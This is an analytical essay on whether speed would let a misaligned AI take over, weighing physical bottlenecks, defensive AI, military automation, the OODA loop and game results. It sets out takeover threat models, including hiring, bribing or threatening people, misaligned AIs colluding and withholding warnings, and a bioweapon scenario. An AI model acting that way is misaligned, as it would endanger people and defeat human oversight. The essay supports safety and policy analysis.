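A stronger argument is that the AI would need people for its own survival, because computers need electricity, and power grids and supply chains need constant human work. In an online debate about logistics, one participant argued that an AI that disabled human society would lose its power supply within weeks or months. To avoid this, it would first have to automate much of the economy, which would take at least a year of experiments and construction. Their opponent replied that the AI could steal money, break into computers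 and then hire, bribe or threaten people to do what it wanted, so it would not have to replace the workers at a power station. The opponent also pointed out that Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The first participant agreed, but said that Stalin took a long time and already held a powerful office.

How long the slow part takes depends on the agent's plan. An agent that needs new factories must spend months or years building them, where people can see the work. An agent that takes control of existing organizations avoids the construction but still depends on people, who may disobey it or reveal what it is doing.

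### Why slow adoption does not settle it

Adoption statistics describe organizations that want to stay within the law, keep their customers and avoid harm. Amodei assumes similar motives in his account of human constraints. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and he leaves unaligned AI to a separate discussion of risks. A drug company needs years of trials to show that its product is safe, a delay that a poisoner does not face. The sepsis tool failed because it missed two thirds of the cases, but an intruder who fails against two thirds of 10,000 targets still gets into more than 3,000.

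Some of the caution still applies. If the first failed attempt exposes the agent and its operators shut it down, a success rate of one third is very poor. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has only a 35% chance of completing all ten. Practice could improve those odds, but practising against the real defender might expose the agent. So attackers may also have to move slowly, for reasons that figures on work hours or clinical trials do not reflect.

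Slow organizational change can hurt the defender as well. A company that takes a year to approve a new tool may keep a misaligned agent out of its systems for that year, but the same slow habits delay the company's response once an attack has begun.

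## The case that humans will have fast machines too

In the earlier example, a defender needs 12 hours to respond because people do all the detecting, deciding and acting. If the defender's agents did those jobs ten times as fast, the response would take 1.2 hours, and an attacker who needs 4.8 hours would lose. People who hold this third view expect both sides to have fast machines, so that speed gives neither a decisive advantage.

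### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the fullest statement of this view in his essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025). It answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

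Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

He starts with biological defence. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune systems might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects some 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number down to one or less, too few for an epidemic to grow. The figures are guesses, and they multiply fully only if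 the measures don't overlap. But air filters and ultraviolet lamps are particularly useful against a fast attacker because they work without anyone having to detect an attack or decide what to do.

Buterin doesn't expect humans to come through such an attack unharmed, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. That risk would be less of a deterrent to agents that expect their developers to shut them down anyway, since they have less to lose.

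These defences could protect whole populations only if the attacking AI does not control all the forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments use locally developed and open-source technology or all rely on one supplier.

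Buterin is more optimistic about hacking than most security experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but if developers had one too, they could remove the flaws before releasing their software. The scenario's AI runs as 100 million copies at 2,400 times human speed. If even that much thinking cannot produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, Buterin writes, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument about where computer security may end up, but organizations will run old, flawed code for years before then.

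He wants to counter persuasion with more varied sources of information and personal AI systems loyal to their users. Getting everyone to adopt them would take too long, but he thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

Buterin concludes that defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants to slow superintelligent AI development and spread defensive capabilities widely, and he opposes a race to build one dominant AI, even a supposedly aligned one.

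### How large a lead is too large

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a well-prepared rival could foil any particular attack. But he expected the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business first, and thought that even a six-month lead would probably be too big. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, though, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

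Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, thought a six-month delay would do little harm, because the attacker would need years to build its physical infrastructure. The argument from bottlenecks thus also supports the case for the defender's machines.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If capability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind always has half the leader's capability. But if growth accelerates until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. In the worst case, the leader makes a sudden leap and uses it to make all the other possible improvements before anyone else.

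A lead in speed alone may be easier to close because defenders can buy fast services too, but they have to set up those services before the attack. Yudkowsky doubted that people would prepare in time. He pointed to AI-induced psychosis, in which conversations with chatbots encourage delusions, and asked why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of these delusions when the problem appeared.

### Whose side the machines are on

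Fast machines help the defender only if they are loyal. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky grants that a balance of power between AI systems is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks the balance no longer helps if the AIs on all sides have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans. He compares these AIs to rebels who mostly behave until they see a chance to act together.

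Disloyal machines could leave the defender worse off than having none. If a government relies on agents to watch for attacks and the agents withhold warnings, its detection time may grow from hours to months, which is long enough for an attacker working at human speed to win.

Karnofsky assumes this coordination and asks what would follow. One of the main disputes in the discussion of Buterin's essay was whether it would happen. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that even thousands of competing companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs could share the same faults. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

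Davidson replied that one AI could betray the others to the humans. People can offer it a reward through legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power is hard to trust in a deal. Finnveden doubted that humans would offer enough, and thought that sufficiently capable AIs would make accusations people couldn't judge. Judging accusations is less of a problem with agents of roughly human ability, because investigators could follow the evidence. But they would still need time, and if checking an accusation took a week, it wouldn't help stop an attack that was over in a day.

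### When keeping up is the danger

Even a loyal machine loses most of its speed if it has to wait for a person to decide. If agents made detection and execution ten times faster in the earlier example but people still took six hours to decide, the response would take 0.2 + 6 + 0.4 = 6.6 hours, and the attacker, who needs 4.8 hours, would win again. The defender can get down to 1.2 hours only by delegating the decision to agents as well.

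Military writers distinguish three degrees of delegation, set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018). With a human in the loop, people select and engage the targets. With a human on the loop, the machine does this but a supervisor can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine does this and nobody can override it. When decisions must be made faster than humans can react, people in or on the loop become a liability. Navies already accept this for defence against incoming missiles, where a ship's crew can set the system to fire by itself.

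Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects the pressure to delegate decisions to machines to spread. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if rivals' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they take the same steps. Each side automates to keep up, but neither gains an advantage and both lose control. Eventually a government's forces could act faster than its leaders can decide.

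Scharre calls the possible result a *flash war*, by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that such a war would be "downright disastrous". Regulators can halt trading on a stock market, but as he pointed out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), war has no arbiter to call "time out".

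### How two automated systems could escalate

United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* describes a feedback loop in which each side's defensive moves confirm the other's fears. Between two states, A and B, it might run like this:

1. A's system estimates a 70% chance that B is about to attack, perhaps because of an error in the data.
2. Following its standing orders, the system disperses A's aircraft and switches on air-defence radars. A's commanders regard both steps as defensive.
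3. B's system detects the aircraft and radars but not the reason for them. A state about to attack would take the same precautions, so the system raises its own estimate and moves B's missiles out of their depots.
4. A's system takes the missiles as confirmation of its first estimate and jams B's radars.
5. B's system cannot distinguish the jamming from the start of an attack. Its orders allow it to fire in self-defence, and it does.

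Both governments approved the rules in advance, but neither decided to start a war.

Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side replies. If every reply is 80% as strong as the move before it, the thirtieth is about a thousandth as strong as the first move, but at 120% it is about 240 times as strong. Faster replies don't change these figures, but they leave people less time to intervene. At one reply a day, leaders have a month to notice what is happening and telephone each other, but at one a minute they have half an hour.

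A person can stop the sequence at the first step. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an automated system would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested a language model might be able to weigh the context and the stakes much as Petrov did.

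In a similar small-scale test for *AI as Strategist*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play strategy scenarios, react to one another's moves and discuss the lessons. The results suggested that even models aware of the risk of escalation can be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves. Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal because he tried only a few models and scenarios, but it is a reason not to rely on a language model to hold back as Petrov did.

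Mazarr expects AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day, which is far slower than automated trading but too fast for many governments. At 36 moves a day, or one every 40 minutes, a government that needs six hours to turn a report into an order would be nine moves behind. Mazarr warns that its leaders might become "helpless observers". Leaders might also be afraid to take back control from the AI, because that would slow their side down.

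### Whether states would hand over the decision

The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined these pressures in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarizes a talk he gave on the same work. In the talk, he asked how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and escalation by speeding up operations and by reducing human control over choices on the battlefield.

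Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that a government may worry about losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Even before any machine fires, that fear could lead it to plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or to give commanders advance permission to launch. Either policy saves time but makes it easier for a false alarm to start a nuclear war.

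Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that governments will go this far. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and war plans already allow for conventional defeat. AI could also give people more time to think by detecting a launch sooner. If missiles take 20 minutes to arrive, detecting them after two minutes instead of eight leaves 18 minutes to decide instead of 12.

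He thinks the outcome will depend mainly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The more confident a state is that it can retaliate, the less reason it has to give machines dangerous powers. Similarly, a company with backups that an intruder can't reach can let people decide how to respond. But retaliation deters only an opponent that has something to lose, and it is unclear what a government could threaten a misaligned agent with.

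Such an agent could also turn the defender's automation against it. The CNAS report warns of "behavioral hacking", the exploitation of an automated system's predictable reactions. An agent that knew B's rules in the example could jam B's radars itself and cause B's system to attribute the jamming to A. *The Politics of Speed* recommends deliberate friction, such as human checks before important actions. These checks would make the trick harder, but they would also bring back some of the delay that the defender automated its decisions to avoid.

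### Where the three cases disagree

The cases for speed, for bottlenecks and for fast machines on both sides differ on five questions of fact:

- Do faster decisions win fights? If the quicker side usually wins even when its decisions are no better, that favours the case that speed alone could decide a conflict.
- Can the decisive steps be sped up? If every workable route to power includes weeks of visible physical work or negotiation, that favours the case that the world sets the pace.
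- Can an attacker make gains irreversible before the defender responds? If victims of sudden attacks have often failed to recover what they lost in the first hours, that favours the case for speed.
- How fast do institutions respond? If governments and companies under attack usually act within hours, bottlenecks will often give them enough time, which favours the case that the world sets the pace.
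- Can defenders use equal speed safely? If AI systems can stop fast attacks without causing comparable damage through false alarms, mistakes or disloyalty, that favours the case that humans will have fast machines too.

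## Does deciding faster win fights?

Military writers who believe that the quicker side usually wins rely mostly on John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the air force in 1975. They call his cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting the OODA loop. Boyd published very little and set out his theory in long slide briefings, which Air University Press collected in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

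### Getting inside an opponent's cycle

Boyd's thinking began with dogfights. Until the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on how quickly a fighter could gain energy by climbing or accelerating, according to *Fast transients?* (2010). Boyd wanted a fighter that could also lose energy quickly, so that its pilot could brake into a turn and make a pursuer overshoot. He called such abrupt changes *fast transients*. In *The Essence of Strategy* (2017), his former colleague Chet Richards quotes the message of Boyd's 1976 briefing on air combat: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives."

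Boyd then applied the idea to war in general. His first examples were American F-86 fighters against Soviet-built MiG-15s in Korea, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli commando raid in 1976. He thought the winner in each case had got inside the opponent's decision cycle, which means changing the situation before the opponent has finished responding to the previous change.

Suppose one side completes a cycle in 10 minutes and the other in 30. The slower commander sees a tank column at noon and has troops moving to block it at 12:30. By then the column's commander has completed three cycles and moved the column elsewhere. The slower commander starts again, and the next order is out of date too. Boyd expected people in this position to lose any coherent picture of events, and to overreact to some threats and underreact to others. The historian Martin van Creveld compared them to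 a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's.

Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and stretch out the opponent's, which means shortening the attack and lengthening the response. Confusion can lengthen the response. The defender in the earlier example needed 2 hours to detect an attack, 6 to decide and 4 to act. If a stream of contradictory reports doubles the detection and decision times, the response takes 20 hours instead of 12, and an attacker who needs 15 hours now wins. Price, in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (2023), argues that uncertainty and doubt are enough to slow an opponent's orientation and make decisions worse, so the defender doesn't have to panic for this to happen.

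### Why Boyd put orientation first

Orientation is the understanding a person uses to interpret events, formed by upbringing, culture, past experience and new information. In the 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd calls it "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes what people notice, decide and do. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet warning of five American missiles because he understood what a real first strike would probably look like. An officer who reacted faster but understood less would have reported the false alarm sooner.

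Boyd also warned that rapid and varied action, without what he called harmony and initiative, ends in confusion and disorder for the side taking it. Larger units have slower cycles because their commanders must take more events into account, so a platoon can get ahead of the plan it is supposed to serve. Boyd admired how the German army handled this problem. Commanders told subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how, and years of shared training let officers predict one another's choices without long messages. He had little faith in the American habit of responding to every failure of command with more sensors, computers and satellites.

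Copies of one AI model might have such a common outlook without years of training. They would also share the model's mistakes, so if one copy misread the defender, the others probably would too.

### What Korea and the blitzkrieg prove

The best-known evidence for Boyd's theory is the claim that American F-86 pilots shot down ten MiG-15s for every aircraft they lost, although the MiG could climb and accelerate better. Boyd credited the F-86's bubble canopy, which let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let the pilot switch manoeuvres sooner. In his view, these features let American pilots get through their cycles faster.

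Stephen Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, shows that the claimed kill ratio against MiGs is not reliable. One detailed reassessment puts the overall ratio at 5.8 to 1, and another historian puts it between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. Some MiGs crashed because the aircraft became unstable at very high speed. In the first eight months of 1952, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing, when American pilots waited above their airfields, and these losses don't show that the Americans won by deciding faster.

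The reassessment that found a ratio of 5.8 breaks it down by opponent. The F-86s achieved 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against everyone else. The canopy and controls were the same in both cases, so most of the difference must have come from the pilots and the circumstances of the fights. When a critic questioned the Korean data, Boyd replied that the idea had come from flight tests of two prototype fighters in the 1970s. Korea is poor evidence for the theory, though the theory may still be right.

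Boyd's record of blitzkrieg campaigns can't show how much of their success came from speed, because he chose the campaigns himself and did not measure either side's decision times. He lists 12 successes, from Poland in 1939 to the Middle East in 1973, and 5 failures, all of them German, in Russia, North Africa and the Ardennes. He credited the same German army with repeatedly getting inside its opponents' decision cycles. Its failures suggest that an early advantage in tempo can run out against an opponent with enough territory and reserves to survive the first defeats.

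### Fast decisions against good ones

Owen Daniels (2021) objects in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, that a fast decision is not necessarily a good one. Speed makes up for poor judgement only when the agent can survive its mistakes and notice them quickly. Suppose a fast agent chooses correctly 60% of the time and takes an hour, while a careful officer chooses correctly 90% of the time and takes three. If the agent notices its failures immediately and can try again, it gets three attempts in that time and has a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If its first mistake exposes it and gets it shut down, its chance is 60%.

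Daniels also argues that timing can matter more than tempo. A commander who springs an ambush before the enemy has entered the valley does worse by acting sooner. A fast agent can decide early and still wait for the right moment, so this is a problem mainly when the agent treats speed as a goal in itself and acts as soon as it can.

Daniels' third doubt is whether a model of two pilots fighting applies to whole campaigns, in which many people run cycles of different lengths. Tom Kratman, a novelist and former infantry officer, makes the same objection more forcefully in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*. He points out that a pilot who loses a leg has usually lost the fight, whereas a general who loses 1% of a corps asks for replacements and carries on. A pilot's hand also obeys at once, but frightened soldiers, cautious subordinates and mud can delay a general's orders. At Leuctra in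 371 BC, the Thebans beat Sparta by massing their left wing fifty ranks deep. Kratman argues that they must have planned and practised this well in advance, and that once the armies were in place the only decision left was to march.

A government is more like Kratman's corps than like a pilot, since it can lose an office or a power station and keep working. The comparison would fail if losing a few people and communication channels would disable a government as losing a hand disables a duellist.

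James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, reports that critics find Boyd's OODA loop too abstract to test and of little use outside air combat. Johnson defends it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, which was all Boyd intended, and criticizes armed forces for adopting only its emphasis on speed. He argues that machines trained on past data can't supply the orientation needed for unprecedented events. That argument is weaker now, because he was writing about systems built for a single task, and today's agents can read an unfamiliar report and propose several explanations for it. His point that an enemy at war tries to change the rules holds up better.

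### How deception exploits speed

An opponent can also directly distort the other side's understanding of the situation. Michael Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, describes a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of varying reliability interpret every event and nobody can check their interpretations in time. Enemies can add false data, so collecting more information may not make events clearer.

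Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College thinks the loop is already becoming a linear sequence he calls predict-act. Software estimates what the enemy will do and acts without a human decision if its confidence in the estimate passes a preset threshold. Because the software acts without identifying the enemy's reasons, it is vulnerable to the behavioral hacking that CNAS warned about.

White is worried about armed forces, but the weakness would also affect misaligned agents. A defender might plant false passwords or orders and watch which ones an agent acts on. The less time the agent spends checking, the better such traps work. An agent 100 times faster than a person could check a great deal and still be first, but only if it can check by thinking, and some checks, such as confirming that a general has left the capital, may take a phone call.

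### Dogfights and drone races

Air combat is a direct test of quick reactions. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which AI pilots flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, by the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot in every round. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, explains that the program often fired while the two aircraft approached head-on. Air forces ban that shot in training because of the risk of collision, and one pilot called it almost impossible for a human. The program learned the shot without being taught it. But the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator, so it hardly had to observe or orient.

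DARPA later put AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 the X-62A, with safety pilots on board, flew against a crewed F-16. The flights showed that software could manoeuvre safely at close range outside a simulator, but DARPA did not publish a score, so it is unclear how much of the advantage carried over to real flight.

In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a program that flew a small racing drone around a course of seven gates using the drone's own camera and motion sensors. Swift raced three human champions, who flew the same kind of drone, and won 15 of 25 races. It reacted to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, or 5.5 times as long. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the opponent's drone, four from colliding with a gate, and two from flying more slowly than the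 human.

Swift reacted more than five times faster than the human pilots, in a drone no more powerful than theirs, and won 60% of its races. The pilots could carry on after a crash if their drones still worked, which Swift had not learned to do. Later programs have done better. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera beat former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

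The programs in these tests were small neural networks trained for one job. A large language model that takes seconds or minutes to reply could not fly a dogfight itself. A misaligned agent would have to build or take over a fast controller like these, and the controller's speed would help only with the task it was trained for.

### Strategy games with the speed turned down

Players of StarCraft II and Dota 2 need more than reflexes, because they must gather resources, scout and fight in real time on a map they can see only in part. Scharre notes that an unrestricted program can control each unit so quickly that it becomes almost unbeatable in small fights. Developers therefore slowed their programs down to test whether the programs could also win by making better decisions.

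DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches published in January 2019. It took about 350 milliseconds to react and made fewer actions per minute than the professionals did, but it could see all the visible parts of the map at once, and in some battles it acted in bursts that no human could match. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live game against a new version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. He kept sending a small force to attack its base, and each time the program made the mistake of promptly bringing its whole army home. He then withdrew and attacked again.

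DeepMind limited a later version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, to 22 actions in any five seconds. That version still ranked above 99.8% of active human players, which it could not have done through speed alone.

OpenAI Five, a team of five programs, beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. Its built-in delay of 200 milliseconds matched human reaction times, but it kept some of its speed advantage because people usually need longer than that to spot an attack, choose a reply and click on the right target. Scharre reports that the programs countered attacks before human players could react and timed their own attacks precisely.

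Its record came from a restricted version of the game. When OpenAI let an audience choose a poor set of characters for it, the program stuck to its usual tactics and played badly. Whenever the game's publisher added characters or changed the map, engineers had to modify the network by hand or train it again. Scharre also thinks programs in both games relied heavily on winning small fights, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. General-purpose agents should cope much better with a changed rule, because they can read a description of it, but they are much slower than the programs that produced these results.

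### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force tested machines on planning, which is closer to what a headquarters does. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments gave battle managers and software similar tactical problems, such as which aircraft to send against a new threat, and compared the courses of action they proposed.

In one round, software produced ten options in about ten seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Robert Claude, the general who described the result, said the software's options were not all completely viable. In a later round, the Air Force reported that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best software was up to 90% faster, or about two minutes, and 97% of its options met the same standard.

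| DASH result | Time for humans | Time for software | Valid options, humans | Valid options, software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier round | 16 minutes | About 10 seconds | Not reported | Some not viable |
| Later round | About 19 minutes | About 2 minutes | 48% | 97% (best system) |

The later result is the best evidence here that fast decisions need not be poor. But it compares the best of several programs with the human teams in general, which favors the software. Nobody carried out the plans against an enemy, so "valid" means that assessors approved of them.

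The software's relative advantage also shrinks when flight time is included. If the target is 30 minutes away, the time from receiving the problem to the strike is 49 minutes when people plan it and 32 minutes when the software does. The software is almost 10 times as fast at planning, but the whole operation is only about 1.5 times as fast. The 17 minutes saved may still determine whether a mobile missile launcher escapes.

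### What extra thinking time buys in chess

Chess players take turns, so a faster thinker gets no extra moves. This makes chess useful for isolating the other advantage of speed, the chance to think more before each move. Chess also has a precise measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The expected score rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

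A chess engine typically plays 50 to 100 rating points, or a little more, above a copy of itself that has half as much time. The gain is large when both have very little time and shrinks as they get more. The table is based on the assumption that the first doubling of time adds 100 points and each later doubling adds 15 fewer than the one before.

| Thinking time compared with opponent | Gain from last doubling (Elo) | Total gain (Elo) | Expected score |
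| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | – | 0 | 50% |
| 2× | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| 4× | 85 | 185 | 74% |
| 8× | 70 | 255 | 81% |
| 16× | 55 | 310 | 86% |
| 32× | 40 | 350 | 88% |
| 64× | 25 | 375 | 90% |

The first doubling of time adds 14 percentage points to the expected score, and the last adds less than two, although it uses 32 times as much additional time. Even if every doubling were worth the same 100 points, each would take twice as much additional time as the one before.

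Speed can substitute for intelligence, as Gwern claims, but only within limits. With the gains in the table, 64 times the thinking time makes up for a deficit of 375 points, roughly the gap between a strong club player and an international master, but not for a deficit of 800. Matches between copies of one engine also tend to exaggerate the gain, because the copies share blind spots and the one that looks further ahead reliably exploits them.

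Strong chess players lose surprisingly little when they have to hurry. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. This left him between a quarter and an eighth of his usual thinking time for each game, yet he performed only about 100 points below his usual rating. That reduction is two to three halvings, so each halving lowered his performance by about 33 to 50 points. In a 2003 study of 23 grandmasters, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found about seven serious blunders per thousand moves in rapid games, compared with five in slow ones.

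Expert chess players recognize most good moves at a glance, so extra minutes change only some of their choices. An experienced crisis manager may have the same ability in a familiar emergency. An attack by AI agents would be unfamiliar, so people facing it might depend on slow deliberation much more than Kasparov did.

### From games to institutions

The machines in these contests had advantages they would lack in a conflict between institutions. The rules were fixed, so the machines could practice an enormous amount. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. No agent can rehearse overthrowing a particular government that way, because it would need an accurate simulation of how the government's officials would behave.

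Feedback in StarCraft was also almost immediate, so a program that picked a bad fight could detect the mistake within seconds. An agent that sends a minister a forged report may wait days to find out whether the minister believed it, and in the meantime it has to choose its next moves without knowing.

Moves in the games also took effect as fast as the players could make them. If an army needs 6 hours to plan an operation and 18 to carry it out, an opponent that plans instantly but also takes 18 hours to carry it out completes four operations for every three of the army's. That lead is useful, but much smaller than the two moves to one in van Creveld's comparison.

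The experiments therefore support Boyd for contests in which people can barely react before the next move arrives. For planning, they show that machines can be both faster and better than people, while the chess results suggest that more thinking time alone brings diminishing returns. None of them tested a fast side against an organization that had reserves and hidden plans and could refuse to engage. Computer networks come closest to game conditions, because an intruder's commands take effect in milliseconds and usually show at once whether they worked.

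## Steps that faster thinking cannot shorten

An intruder in a computer network rarely has to wait long, but most other plans for gaining power include steps that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for a truck to arrive, cells to grow or an official to call back. A formula from computer engineering gives the point at which extra speed stops helping.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against relying on machines built from many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, and had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even if the rest of the work took no time at all, the machine would be only five to seven times as fast.

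The paper contains no equations, but engineers later turned its argument into a formula called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a task's time goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole task goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. In the earlier example, an attacker who was ten times as fast at half the work cut a 48-hour attack to 26.4 hours, so the whole attack went 1.8 times as fast. Even infinite speed at that half could only have doubled the pace.

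### What a fourteenfold token rate bought

In July 2026 Cerebras tested GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office tasks, at the standard speed and on the Ultrafast service, which produces tokens up to 14 times as fast. The model finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast, with no loss of quality. Cerebras sells the hardware that Ultrafast runs on, so it had an interest in a good result.

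If Ultrafast generated tokens at the full 14 times the standard rate, Amdahl's law gives 1/5.6 = (1 − p) + p/14, so *p*, the share of the original time spent generating tokens, is about 0.88. In a task that originally took 100 minutes, token generation took about 88 minutes and everything else, such as opening files and running programs, took 12. Ultrafast cuts the 88 minutes to about 6 but leaves the 12 unchanged. Infinitely fast token generation would make the task about 8.7 times as fast. If the service averaged only ten times the standard rate, the same 5.6-fold speedup would imply a token share of 91% and a maximum speedup of about 11 times.

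The limit is lower for agents that depend more on outside programs. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries Experimentation Framework* (2026), Park, Liu and colleagues timed three agent programs on coding, command-line and research tasks. Running tools took between 13% and 48% of the total time. At 48%, an agent would only be about twice as fast even if the model generated tokens instantly. Tool waits also vary widely. On one set of web research tasks in *SPORK* (2026), the median wait was 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty lasted 70 seconds or more.

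Engineers can remove some of this delay. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes a task that needs 30 requests to the model, so each extra second per request adds half a minute. Better software can avoid repeated work between requests, so the limit of 8.7 applies to the tools of July 2026 and could rise. But these were tasks an agent could complete inside a computer, without waiting for a person's answer or a delivery.

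### How long the slow steps take

Signals between continents cause the shortest delays. *New York, USA → London, UK RTT* (2026), a network operator's test page, gives an average of 63.7 milliseconds in October 2026 for a message from New York to London and its reply. The round trip would take about 55 milliseconds through optical fibre laid along the shortest route, so better cables could shorten it only slightly. The delay has changed little since Converge Digest's *New Hibernia Express Cable Timed at Record 58.95ms Latency for NY-London* (2015). A model running at 750 tokens a second writes about 48 tokens in 64 milliseconds, so one exchange hardly delays it. A thousand exchanges in a row take about a minute, but an agent can avoid most of that delay by running on a computer near its target.

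Moving people and goods can take hours or weeks. A flight from New York to London takes about seven hours, and a container ship typically needs two weeks or more to cross the Pacific. A truck averaging 80 kilometres an hour takes seven hours to travel 560 kilometres. A fast planner might shorten the trip by finding a nearer supplier, but once the truck has left, faster thinking won't make it arrive sooner.

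Faster thinking does not make cells divide faster. The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, while many human cells in a laboratory divide about once a day. A thousandfold increase takes ten divisions, or a little over three hours for the bacteria and ten days for the human cells.

Testing a medicine on people takes longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. American regulators authorized it on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 days out of 342. Vaccines usually take years, and companies and governments saved far more than 2 days by overlapping trial stages and making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

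Factories take a year or more to build even when everything goes well. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and began delivering cars to customers in January 2020, which was unusually quick. The chipmaker TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024.

Legal procedures have minimum durations because people need time to respond. A defendant in a US federal civil case normally has 21 days to answer a complaint, and a British general election takes place 25 working days after Parliament dissolves. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". But a judge can issue an emergency order within hours, and an attacker can ignore the law. The fixed periods delay only an agent that needs a result other people will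 accept as legal, such as ownership of a company.

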